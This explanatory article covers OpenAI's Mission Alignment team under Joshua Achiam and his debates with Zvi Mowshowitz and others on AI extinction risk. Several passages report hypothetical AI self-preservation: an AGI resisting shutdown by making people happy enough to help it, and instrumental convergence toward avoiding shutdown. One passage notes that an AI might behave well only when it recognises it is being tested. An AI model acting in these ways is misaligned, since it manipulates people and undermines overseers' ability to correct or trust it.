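# OpenAI's Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam

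## What was the Mission Alignment team, and what was it asked to do?

The Mission Alignment team was a small group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, led the team from its creation in September 2024 until the company disbanded it in early 2026. The team was concerned with whether OpenAI could fulfil its stated mission and whether employees and the public understood that mission. Accounts of its purpose otherwise differ, and some describe the work of another team with a similar name.

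### OpenAI's mission and two kinds of alignment

OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. At an event published as OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Achiam used the definition of AGI in the company's Charter, its statement of principles, which is an AI system that can do most of the economically valuable work people do today. According to a Charter passage quoted in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, the company would try to build safe AGI directly but would also consider its "mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". OpenAI could therefore succeed as a business without fulfilling its mission, or the reverse.

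Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement across nine years of OpenAI's tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. OpenAI maintains that safety has remained part of the mission. *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones, and calls it core to the mission for that reason. Still, the repeated rewording leaves some room for argument about what the mission requires.

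In AI research, "alignment" on its own is a technical term for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the job posting *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI says its Alignment Science team works on training models to understand what users are asking for, act on it within safety limits, verify what they did and report their limitations honestly. A researcher in this field might give a model programming tasks it cannot finish, measure how often it reports the failure, and adjust the training until it does so more often.

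Mission alignment applies the word "alignment" to the company. Achiam gave an example in October 2025, just after OpenAI had reorganised into a nonprofit foundation that governs a for-profit public benefit corporation. The board's Safety and Security Committee decides what OpenAI releases and sets its safety standards. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Achiam explained that the new governance rules require the committee's directors to consider only the mission when they make those decisions, and he presented this as one way the company had "continued the mission alignment". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, added that the directors' legal duties to a nonprofit oblige them to decide that way.

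A rule of this kind does not change the model itself. Success at one sort of alignment also does not ensure the other. A company could build a perfectly obedient system and keep the benefits for a few people, and a company with the best intentions could build a system that deceives its users.

### The announcement of September 2024

Achiam's appointment came during a leadership crisis. On 25 September 2024, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, published her farewell note to colleagues (Brice, 2024). Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were leaving too. News also broke that day of a plan to remove the nonprofit board's control over the business. OpenAI later modified the plan.

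Sam Altman, the chief executive, responded with a note to staff that he also posted on social media. The copy Fortune (2024) embedded is dated 26 September, but Altman wrote in it that Murati had told him "this morning", which fits the 25th.

Altman's note is mostly about who would take over from whom, and it describes Achiam's job in one sentence. As "Head of Mission Alignment", a new role, he would work across the company to ensure that "we get all pieces (and culture) right" for OpenAI to succeed at its mission. Altman did not say what the pieces were, and he did not mention a team, staff or any authority to approve or stop anything. Achiam was one of six people who would now report directly to Altman, alongside the new head of research and the chief scientist.

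Achiam had by then spent seven years at the company. He earned bachelor's degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida, hoping at first to work towards faster-than-light travel. Around 2013, he decided that artificial intelligence might be the better route to problems of that size. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, where he researched reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from trial and error. He started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017 and joined full-time that December as a safety researcher, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom reports on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company then had about 50 people, and to Achiam it felt like an extension of a graduate student lab. He later wrote *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, teaching materials on reinforcement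 learning.

An episode from those early years gave Achiam a reputation as a defender of safety. In February 2018 Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a staff meeting that he was leaving and that he worried a rival, DeepMind, would reach AGI first. Achiam testified in 2026 that Musk's proposal sounded like a race and seemed reckless, that he challenged it, and that Musk called him a jackass. Musk denied calling anyone that. Colleagues gave Achiam a trophy to mark the exchange.

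His interests had also shifted in a way that suited the new post. At the event in 2026, OpenAI published his account of the change. He began with technical methods, then came to think that some safety questions have no algorithmic answer, because society has to negotiate what risk is acceptable. He thought people would have to say what they felt good and bad about, gradually turn that into specifications everyone could accept, and only then build those into the technology. On this view, technical alignment researchers need someone else to work out the specifications first.

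### What the team inherited

A second OpenAI team disbanded a month after Altman's note. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage announced that he was resigning as senior advisor for AGI Readiness and that his team would not continue. Its economic researchers would move under the company's new chief economist, and the other members would go to various teams. Brundage was working closely with Achiam on the "transfer of some projects to the Mission Alignment team he is building". The words "he is building" are the best evidence that Achiam was still putting the team together in October 2024.

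Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on the company's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. When he left, he judged that neither OpenAI, any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, later testified in the Musk case that its members thought about the risks of AGI and how to mitigate them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that they worried particularly about "concentrations of power", with a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability.

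Brundage did not say which projects moved. That matters for judging what Achiam's team was, because telling a board where its company falls short is a different job from explaining the company's purpose to newcomers. Achiam later listed international security and risks that existing safety frameworks miss among his topics, which overlap somewhat with the readiness agenda. But he had been thinking about the long-term consequences of AI since his first years at OpenAI, so the overlap does not show that the work came from Brundage.

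### Conflicting accounts of the remit

In the biography that accompanied Achiam's public appearances, OpenAI wrote that he supported the organisation in "defining and evangelizing the mission". When news broke in February 2026 that the team had been disbanded, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that it had been a support unit that explained the mission and AI's impact to employees and the public. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua carried that statement in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, and the AI newsletter Data Phoenix gave much the same account.

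These descriptions are similar, but some give the team a more ambitious job than others. Altman's note was about getting the company right. The biography's phrase "defining" the mission still implies some say over what OpenAI is trying to do. The spokesperson mentioned only explaining the mission, at a time when OpenAI had reason to make the team sound dispensable. Data Phoenix also reported, without attribution, that the team was meant to keep internal operations consistent with the mission, which is closer to Altman's wording. Altman's note is the best guide to the original intention, since he wrote it when he created the post and addressed it to the people Achiam would be working with. It is harder to tell how much of that intention survived in practice.

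TechCrunch's report of the disbanding gave a very different picture, one that would make Mission Alignment a technical safety team. It quoted OpenAI text about AI systems that follow human intent even in adversarial conditions, where someone is trying to make the system misbehave.

The passage on adversarial conditions belongs to a different group. It appears in OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on the company's Alignment Research Blog, which a member of the Alignment team introduced to the wider research community in *Announcing*. The post doesn't mention Mission Alignment, and it ends with a notice that the Alignment and Safety Systems teams are hiring. Two OpenAI job postings use nearly the same language. *Researcher, Alignment* describes the Alignment team as dedicated to AI systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", including in "adversarial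 or high-stakes" scenarios. *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes the same team as working to keep increasingly capable systems controllable and auditable.

Testimony in the Musk trial confirms that these were separate teams. In May 2026, three months after the news that Mission Alignment had been disbanded, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, listed OpenAI's safety groups in court. According to Lopatto and Field, the list included the alignment team, which helps train models to align with human values. The list doesn't show whether OpenAI ever counted Mission Alignment as a safety group, because that team no longer existed.

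It is easy to mistake Mission Alignment for OpenAI's technical alignment team. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who later wrote at length about Achiam's views on AI risk, at first took him for OpenAI's head of alignment. Readers who confuse the two teams will wrongly conclude that OpenAI closed down its research on controlling AI systems in February 2026. That research had its own team and continued.

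### Members, work and powers

Platformer, which broke the news in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, reported that the team had seven employees. Data Phoenix reported six or seven. Achiam is the only member either outlet named.

The fullest description of the team's work comes from a company event in October 2025. The host was Natalie Cone, who runs the OpenAI Forum, a community of outside experts. She said that Achiam's team had been collaborating with philanthropists, had recently held a gathering for faculty members, and led much of the work that Forum members took part in. Those members had consulted for OpenAI, evaluated its models and given feedback. Cone was publicly thanking a colleague, and she did not say which of these projects the team had designed or what came of them.

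Achiam also described OpenAI's outreach to charities at the same event. The company had run a "1,000 Nonprofit Jam" in many cities, where charity workers tried out AI tools. It had consulted a commission on the future of its nonprofit arm, and it was putting $50 million into partnerships with small community organisations. Achiam clearly knew some of this work first-hand, and recalled teachers at the jam who used AI to prepare classroom materials. But he used "we" throughout to mean the company, so his remarks do not show how much of the outreach his team did.

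In February 2026, Achiam said that his own work as head of mission alignment had focused on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use AI to help people, and new kinds of risk that current safety frameworks might not cover. This is closer to a research agenda than to the communications work that the spokesperson described. But no known paper or policy carries the team's name, so any results probably stayed inside the company or went into other people's work.

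The claim that the team had formal power over products rests on two Chinese articles about Achiam's departure in July 2026. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, published by the business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) wrote that Achiam no longer had the right to review new products before launch after the team ended, which implies that he once had it. 吕 gave no source. A day later, in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, 徐 (2026) wrote that Achiam had lost a veto over actual business, and attributed this to unnamed Silicon Valley analysts.

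No first-hand source supports either version. There is no such power in Altman's note or in OpenAI's biography of Achiam. When Achiam explained in October 2025, while he still held the post, who decides on releases, he named the board's Safety and Security Committee and did not mention a review by his own team. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. Achiam may well have argued for or against particular launches, since he reported to the chief executive and his job was to work across the company, but that is much weaker than a right to review them.

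## How dangerous did Achiam think AI was?

Achiam thought advanced AI could lead to human extinction and that people should work to prevent it. But he thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to kill everyone within ten years, and he was scathing about people who gave that outcome a substantial probability. He made these arguments in social media posts between 2021 and early 2024, before he led the Mission Alignment team. The posts are evidence of what he believed when he took the job, but they aren't statements of the team's position.

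*Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (Mowshowitz, 2024) quotes many of these posts and replies to them. Mowshowitz published it the month after Achiam's appointment, partly to apologise for having portrayed him as denying that there was a real risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Achiam looked over a draft and confirmed that it had no major errors, so the quotations are probably accurate. But Mowshowitz chose which posts to quote, and he is far more worried about AI than Achiam was.

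### A real risk with a low probability

In March 2021, Achiam called himself "one of the x-risk people". X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In April 2023 he wrote that this risk was real "even if unlikely", that AGI made several forms of it more likely, and that people should definitely reduce it. In March 2024 he called total pessimism baseless but found unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible".

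Achiam wanted people to discuss how likely particular scenarios were and to stop arguing over whether doom was certain or impossible. Mowshowitz agreed in principle but thought the method was biased in practice, because someone who adds up the probabilities of the disasters they can think of treats every future they failed to imagine as safe. Mowshowitz believes good outcomes will happen only if people engineer them. His warning about the method is fair, but anyone who counts the unimagined futures as bad needs a reason for that too.

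Achiam thought that safety researchers underrated accidents with obedient systems. For example, people might ask a helpful AI to solve a scientific problem, and the solution might let someone build a superweapon. Even a perfectly aligned system could miss the danger if its users compartmentalized the relevant information. Mowshowitz found it obvious that this could happen, but he would "happily accept" that level of risk if people otherwise had AI under control, because he thought most of the danger lay in getting it under control at all.

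### The one-in-a-million estimate

In a post clarifying an earlier one, Achiam put the probability of "everyone dead in 10 years" at one in a million. He said only that the probability of everyone being dead in 100 years was much less than 100%. Mowshowitz does not date the post but takes the ten years to end in 2032, which would place the estimate in 2022. Elsewhere, Achiam wrote that anyone who saw a 5–10% or greater chance that AGI would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" was "absolutely not thinking clearly".

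Both statements concern narrow events. Achiam's estimate does not cover a case in which an AI system seizes irreversible control in 2031 and humanity dies out in 2060, because people would still be alive in 2032, even though doom was already inevitable. It also leaves out a future in which people survive indefinitely with no say over what happens to them. Someone who gives a 10% chance to doom in a wider sense that includes these outcomes is therefore not contradicting him. Mowshowitz saw the distinction and thought it made the figure "less crazy", but he still found it highly alarming.

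His main objection was model error, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong. Suppose Achiam is 99% sure of the model that gives him one in a million, and leaves 1% for a rival model that gives 5%. The rival model alone contributes 1% of 5%, which is 0.05%, or 500 times one in a million. To keep the total near one in a million, Achiam would have to give the rival model a probability of no more than 1 in 50,000, which is a lot of confidence to have about a technology nobody had yet built.

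Achiam could answer that the 5% is the probability of a different event. If the rival model gives 5% to doom in the wider sense but only 0.1% to everyone being dead by 2032, the same calculation gives one in 100,000, which is ten times his figure instead of 500 times. He could add that this kind of calculation makes any frightening theory look serious if people are unwilling to give it less than 1%. Both replies are reasonable, but they only narrow the gap. His figure makes more sense as a loose way of writing "extremely small", the words he put next to it, than as the result of a calculation.

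One of Achiam's own essays is also in some tension with so low a number. *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, which he was linking to by November 2022, compares two pictures of AGI's impact. The first resembles chaos theory, in that small actions during a short window decide whether the whole future is saved or lost. The second resembles statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves from the average of its many molecules. In this view, many AI systems develop gradually, individual shocks average out, and the worst outcomes are improbable.

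Achiam placed himself at about 10% the first view and 90% the second. If he meant a 10% probability that the chaos picture is right, then his overall estimate allows at most a one in 100,000 chance of everyone dying within ten years under that picture. He may have meant only a blend of attitudes. Either way, he is less certain in the essay than in the posts. He grants in the essay that the question is unsettled, and warns that careless decisions about AI could do a lot of harm or shut people out of much of its future benefit.

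### How soon, and how suddenly

On 12 November 2022, Achiam posted a long thread to clarify his views. He expected AGI "within two decades with things getting weird soon", and called these timelines "short-ish". The AI researcher David Krueger replied the next day that the thread made many good points that people working on existential risk underappreciated, but that he had several significant disagreements (Krueger 2022).

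Also on 12 November, Achiam wrote that other people's "claimed timelines and probabilities" were "way, way out of connection to reality". In the thread, he was objecting to high probabilities of extinction within ten years. Mowshowitz took the remark as a dismissal of short AGI timelines, and pointed out that many people at OpenAI, including Altman, had since adopted them. Achiam's position was roughly that AGI was likely to come soon but unlikely to kill everyone soon.

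Achiam's 2022 guess about AGI now looks slow. He thought the field was about a decade into laying its foundations and had about another decade to go. His "within two decades" still holds, but only because the window was so wide. In January 2025, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicted "AGI level" technical capabilities within two to four years. In an interview published in August 2026, Achiam and Jaffee's *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026), Achiam argued that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. If he is right, that era began less than four years after his 2022 thread.

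The change matters for the one-in-a-million estimate. For AI to kill everyone by 2032, a sufficiently capable system has to exist in time, turn against people, defeat them, and leave no survivors. Achiam did not say which of these steps he found so improbable. If in 2022 he thought AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in time, and he now thinks it may be here, then his estimate should rise by up to a factor of ten, all else being equal. He has not given a new figure in any known later statement.

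He was more confident that AI would not improve explosively. In April 2023, he called a "hard take off", a very fast jump to vastly superhuman AI, extremely unlikely and "largely ruled out on physical grounds". He had given some of his reasoning in the 2022 thread, where he predicted bottlenecks in many fields. These might not hold for decades, but he expected them to rule out superintelligence in the first week after AI began improving itself. He seems to have kept this view. According to *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, a summary of his interviews and papers, he conjectured in 2026 that the finite computation available per unit of energy and volume could eventually cap a model's intelligence. He could not say how far away the cap was, and a distant one would do little to slow progress in the meantime.

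The most direct challenge has come from a member of OpenAI's own board, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was several months to several years. Once AI does the research, better training methods produce more and better AI researchers, which can then find still better methods. Christiano saw a meaningful risk that this feedback loop would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though he described the evidence about the loop as very uncertain.

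These are forecasts, and they don't refute what Achiam said about the first week. But a feedback loop that took a year would be consistent with the bottlenecks he described and would still leave governments very little time to react, so his argument against a sudden takeoff is less reassuring than it seems.

Christiano also gave numbers in a lecture in November 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misalignment would prevent people from living normally within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that he suggested AI may try to take over within three years. The 20% estimate is 200,000 times Achiam's figure. Christiano's event is much broader, since it includes disruption that most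 people would survive, but it would have to be narrowed a great deal to bring his estimate down to Achiam's.

### Instrumental convergence and the quarrel with Yudkowsky

The fear that AI will deliberately kill everyone owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for two decades that AI smarter than people would be lethal by default. One of his key concepts is instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, an AI told to cure a disease and an AI told to win at chess can both benefit from more computers, and neither can finish if someone switches it off.

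In March 2023, Achiam argued that nobody had shown this to be inevitable. He pointed out that any goal "make X true" can be rewritten as a longer goal, "make X true by means of action series Y". An AI with the goal of getting coffee into a cup might find it useful to seize the kitchen, but if its goal were to do so by walking to the machine and pressing one particular button, it would have no use for any other action.

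Harmless goals of this kind therefore exist for every outcome, and the question is how common they are. Achiam raised the possibility that dangerous goals have "measure zero", meaning they are so sparse among all possible goals that a random pick would almost surely miss them. If so, a slightly misaligned AI would almost surely have a harmless goal. But his main point, written in capitals, was "WE DON'T KNOW", and he accused people worried about extinction of treating the thesis as an article of faith.

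Mowshowitz accepted the construction but thought it absurd to suppose that dangerous goals have measure zero among the goals people would plausibly give an AI. He noted that people spend most of their lives on intermediate aims and that almost any big goal requires them. Achiam was considering every goal that anyone could write down, while Mowshowitz was considering only those someone would actually want pursued. Mowshowitz's set is more relevant. People want a capable AI because they cannot spell out the series of actions themselves, so the goals they give it will usually leave the means open.

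A stronger argument on Yudkowsky's side concerns plans rather than goals. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* asks the reader to imagine a plan drawn at random from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as building a fast-running emulation of a human brain. It argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because the danger is inherent in any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state so hard to reach. This avoids Achiam's objection because it assumes nothing about the AI's goals. But like Achiam's own argument, it treats the possibilities as if they were drawn at random, when developers train AI systems on human writing and human feedback, which may make some plans or goals far more likely than others.

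Experiments could help where counting does not. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that existing models already showed instrumental convergence fairly consistently when testers gave them a goal and a reason to behave that way, though he cited no particular study. Such tests can show that the behaviour is possible, which is enough to show that "measure zero" is no practical reassurance. They do not show how often the behaviour appears in ordinary work, where nobody has set up a conflict. That question is much closer to the one Achiam wanted people to investigate.

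In his 2022 thread, Achiam made another argument that grants more to Yudkowsky. He supposed that an AGI might well want to stop people from shutting it down, but thought that killing them would be a silly way to do it. The AGI could instead make people so happy that they wanted to help it. This is a reason to expect humans to survive, but a pessimist could accept the whole argument and still consider the result a loss of control.

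In March 2023 Achiam wrote that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". Yudkowsky had called for an international halt to large AI training runs, backed if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, told Achiam that he was misreading a policy proposal as a call for individual violence, and that everyone who supports a law supports the use of force against those who break it. Mowshowitz agreed. They were right that enforcing a treaty differs from inciting murder, but Yudkowsky's proposal also applied to countries that refused to sign, which makes it more drastic than ordinary law enforcement.

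Achiam also claimed that almost all of Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been wrong. Mowshowitz asked two AI models about the predictions, and both leaned towards rating them "mostly true". This is poor evidence, because when a reader asked one of the models the same question about Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI with a very different record of predictions, it rated his predictions mostly true as well.

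### AI with power, and how to make it safe

Achiam thought AI would not have to take power from people, as it does in Yudkowsky's scenario, because they would give it "freely". In April 2023 he argued that there was market demand for AI to make increasingly complex decisions with little or no human oversight, and that any safety strategy that relied on keeping AI away from power was "dead on arrival".

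Achiam wanted developers to work out safe behaviour one field at a time. For an AI that handles money, they would have to prevent decisions that risk massive losses, limit its spending on its own computing power and retraining, and stop it from swaying politics. In each field, they would build datasets and define constraints on outcomes, then turn those into specific training objectives. General questions, such as how to detect power-seeking, seemed useless to him by comparison.

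Mowshowitz agreed that people would hand over power, and thought this would be extremely hard to prevent. But he doubted that the remedy would withstand the same market pressures. Customers want general-purpose agents that can act on vague instructions, and developers cannot write a complete set of constraints for an undefined task.

The two then misunderstood each other over the example of Joshua Browder, an entrepreneur who had given an AI agent access to his bank account and email and reported that it was saving him money. Achiam took this as a reason to think that extinction through competition for resources was unlikely, since conditions favoured "enthusiastic collaboration", by which he seems to have meant collaboration between people and AI. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should expect the AI systems to collaborate with each other, when every user would send out an agent to compete with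 everyone else's. Achiam's example does not address that danger, because each agent could serve its owner faithfully while the competition between them left people with less and less control.

Achiam's broader answer to AI risk was ordinary engineering discipline. In March 2021 he wrote that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. They would have to identify hazards, rank them, and set out the analysis so that others could follow it. Engineers at a chemical plant do something like this when they list the ways a tank could leak, rank them by likelihood and severity, and add a safeguard for each. Achiam thought it was astonishingly foolish for people worried about extinction to reject such methods.

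Mowshowitz considered these practices necessary and said that some major AI companies fell well short of them. He thought someone with Achiam's commitment to them was valuable at OpenAI. But he did not expect the practices to be enough, except perhaps by making developers realise that they had to stop. A capable AI might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Standard practice can include checks for this, but its record in other industries comes from hazards, such as leaking tanks, that do not plan ahead.

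Some of Achiam's technical research followed the same approach. In work on rule-based rewards, summarised in *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, he and his co-authors wrote explicit rules for how a language model should respond, and a second model graded its answers against them during training. In their experiments, this improved measured safety behaviour with relatively little human data, and developers could change a rule without collecting a large new set of human judgements. The method suits problems where someone can state the right behaviour in advance. In December 2022 Achiam complained that almost nobody in alignment thought writing such a specification was the most important task. A year later he was pleased that researchers had begun to discuss it.

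### Whose values?

In July 2023, Achiam criticised alignment researchers who wanted AI to share human values but made little effort to understand the range of values people hold. He anticipated the reply that preventing extinction comes first, and called it the "ultimate cop out". He argued that if survival depends on AI sharing human values, researchers have to know what they are trying to protect. That might be the human body, present-day politics, or people's freedom to change such things, and in the last case someone has to say what counts as free.

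Mowshowitz replied that his side had struggled with this problem for years. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, because nobody can write down human values correctly today. Mowshowitz wanted to keep people alive and in control so they could choose the values later. Developers can learn how to make an AI follow a given set of values before anyone decides which values to use, and he feared that choosing too early would lock in a mistake.

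The disagreement also affects estimates of risk, because two people could expect the same future and still report very different risks. Achiam thought that people debating extinction neglected gradual transformations of humanity, which one person might see as a catastrophe and another as a utopia. Mowshowitz mostly counts such futures as successes, and acknowledged that his estimate of the probability of doom would be higher if he didn't.

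Mowshowitz is right that developers can work on control before the public agrees about values. But Achiam had also asked which kinds of AI influence on people's opinions are legitimate, and that question is harder to postpone. If people take advice from AI systems for years before making the choice Mowshowitz wants to preserve, the systems will already have shaped what those people want.

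## What did Achiam say about AI's effects on society and about OpenAI's conduct?

In January 2025 Achiam complained in a social media thread that the world wasn't taking seriously enough how AI would upset arrangements that look stable, from international politics to people's emotional dependence on each other. That October he gave a talk loosely based on the thread at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Eli described the event as a gathering of about 350 AI lab leaders, safety activists, political advisers and journalists, with a "slightly doomy" mood.

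### The Intelligence Age

Achiam published the recording and the thread together in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*. In his summary of the talk, he says AI will test markets, institutions and people's sense of purpose. According to the thread, the prices of goods and labour will change first, then businesses, institutions and countries will have to change strategy, and finally people will have to ask what they are for if machines can do everything they care about. For example, law firms pay juniors to review contracts because nobody else can do it at that price. If software can, salaries will fall first, and then the firms will need another way to train future partners.

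He expected these changes to begin in this decade and continue "well through the century". He thought this period would be turbulent even if it went well. These predictions are mostly too broad to check, except the one about prices, which economists can measure.

In February 2026, OpenAI's policy newsletter published Achiam's first essay as Chief Futurist, *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. He wrote that the agricultural revolution took millennia, the industrial revolution centuries and the internet decades, but that AI was about to transform the world "over just a few years".

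The comparison is uneven because agriculture took millennia to spread and reshape how people lived, while much of Achiam's evidence about AI concerns how fast the models improved. He also noted that one person in ten was using ChatGPT regularly about three years after its release, but using a chatbot is a much smaller change than giving up hunting for farming. At an OpenAI event the same month, he acknowledged that changes in society were lagging the technology "somewhat significantly". His earlier timetable, in which changes would start soon and last for decades, fits that lag better.

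His best evidence on the technology was a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The graph shows estimates of the longest task a model can finish with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a person. Achiam put the figure at 5 to 10 hours for the best models and said that it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 54 to 108 hours in two years, or one to three working weeks. But a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, which is one reason capability can grow faster than its effects on the economy.

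Achiam looked to the World Wide Web for an idea of how AI might affect society. The web led to online shopping and the rapid spread of ideas, but it also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns, put one country's private data inside another's borders, and helped private firms sell satellite intelligence that only militaries used to have. Countries that invested in shared platforms also found new ways to prosper together. This precedent is a good reason to expect surprises from AI, but it offers little help in predicting them. Achiam expected AI to have an even wider range of consequences, good and bad, and saw his job as spotting both kinds early.

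Achiam took some comfort from the industrial revolution, when cities became filthy and people gradually agreed on standards to clean them up. But that took a long time, and he said AI will allow much less. He doubted that markets would adapt quickly enough, and he personally favoured new or expanded social safety nets.

He also thought investors could misjudge who would lose. IBM's share price had reportedly fallen about 10% on talk that an AI product could write COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems still use and that IBM knows well. Achiam suggested that IBM might gain in the long run, because customers already trusted it and its experts could do more with the new tools. He concluded that people need access to AI and the knowledge to use it. His conclusion is plausible for an established firm with loyal customers, but much less so for a worker whose skill loses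 market value because of the tool. OpenAI also sells access to AI, so the call for safety nets is better evidence of Achiam's own priorities than his call for access.

### How thinking longer could shift power

The essay's second theme was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Achiam thought it had surprising consequences for market competition, investment, science and contests between nations. He explained the last of these at the event.

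His argument starts from the fact that a model often does better if it thinks for longer. Longer thinking doesn't help with a question about today's weather, but it lets a model explore and compare several approaches to a hard mathematical problem. Achiam expected further research to make much longer thinking useful. Strategy seems likely to benefit, as in chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will almost always beat one that looks five ahead. A country with much more computing power than its rival could therefore get better strategic advice and carry out its plans more successfully.

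Every country then has a reason to match or exceed its rivals' computing power. But if one pulls too far ahead, the others may feel threatened, and a crisis could follow. Achiam compared this to the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to work out how to live with nuclear missiles. He wanted similar research on AI, particularly on "off ramps" that would let countries back out of an escalating confrontation.

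He didn't explain the effect on markets in the same detail. By the same logic, if two firms rented the same model, the richer one could get better decisions by paying for it to think longer.

The chess example makes the advantage look easier to gain than it is. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possibility needs about 35 times as much computing power for each extra move it looks ahead. Looking ten moves ahead instead of five would take roughly 50 million times as much. Real chess programs need far less because they ignore most of the hopeless moves, but the computing power required still multiplies with each extra move. A country with ten times its rival's computing power might therefore see only a little further ahead.

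Politics is also harder to predict than chess. If an AI has a 90% chance of predicting each step correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. If it doesn't know what the other government wants, it can't make up for that by thinking longer.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which Achiam co-wrote that month, explains why a small lead might still matter. Some plans contain traps, which look attractive until a planner considers enough steps. Suppose that moving an army's supplies to a new port looks good for seven steps but turns out to be a disaster at the eighth. A planner who can see eight steps ahead can set this trap, and one who can see only seven will walk into it. A modest increase in computing power could then suddenly open up new options. The paper doesn't measure how often real military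 plans work this way.

### The paper on international security

The paper is dated 6 February 2026. Its first author is Jason Pruet, a physicist from the US national laboratories who joined Achiam in his new Chief Futurist role. The other authors are Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber, who also worked at OpenAI, and Achiam, who is listed last. The paper does not indicate which parts Achiam wrote. The acknowledgements list 18 interviewees, including a former US national security adviser and the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

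Pruet and colleagues argue that AI will affect relations between countries mainly by changing the basis of national power, and only secondarily through particular weapons. They compare AI to the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea. Its makers intended it for commercial shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

Faster science is one way this could happen. The authors imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines progress ten times as fast. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and by 2040 the science would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, are supposed to stay hidden until they retire in the 2080s. That date comes from Laird (2026), *AI and International Security*, a sympathetic commentary with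 the same main title as the paper. Before the last of these submarines first went to sea, the science of detecting them would already be about fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of its service.

This is a scenario, not a forecast. The authors reported that AI showed promise for finding better superconductors, which could make magnetic submarine detectors more practical, but that nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

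Computing power is a second possible source of change. The authors describe two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI and must decide whether to attack its rival's AI programme. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, falling behind does the weaker country less harm than a war would, so it waits. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may seem less harmful than falling behind. For example, if a war would do the weaker country 10 units of harm, it has no reason to attack if falling behind would do 2, but a strong reason if falling behind would do 50.

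The authors associate the gradual case with people who see AI as a normal technology. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote given at a machine learning conference in Seoul and published by AI as Normal Technology, defends that view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself.

The third change is that AI might uncover secrets. It might work out what ministers said in private from what their government did afterwards, or rediscover classified science without stealing anything. British intelligence, for instance, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers published the idea.

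Pruet and colleagues don't know how likely any of this is, and they consider that a problem in itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". When experts disagree this much, expensive preparations seem premature and governments put them off. The authors suggest that the resulting calm may be a "false stability", which would end if the capabilities arrived before governments had prepared.

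Most of their recommendations are therefore about gathering information. They want large studies of how much AI speeds up science, and ways to predict how well future models could uncover secrets. They propose measuring how much AI output each country can sustain, and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. They think AI companies should supply technical information, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War, within a much larger effort that includes governments and outside researchers. They do not propose a treaty or a limit on AI development.

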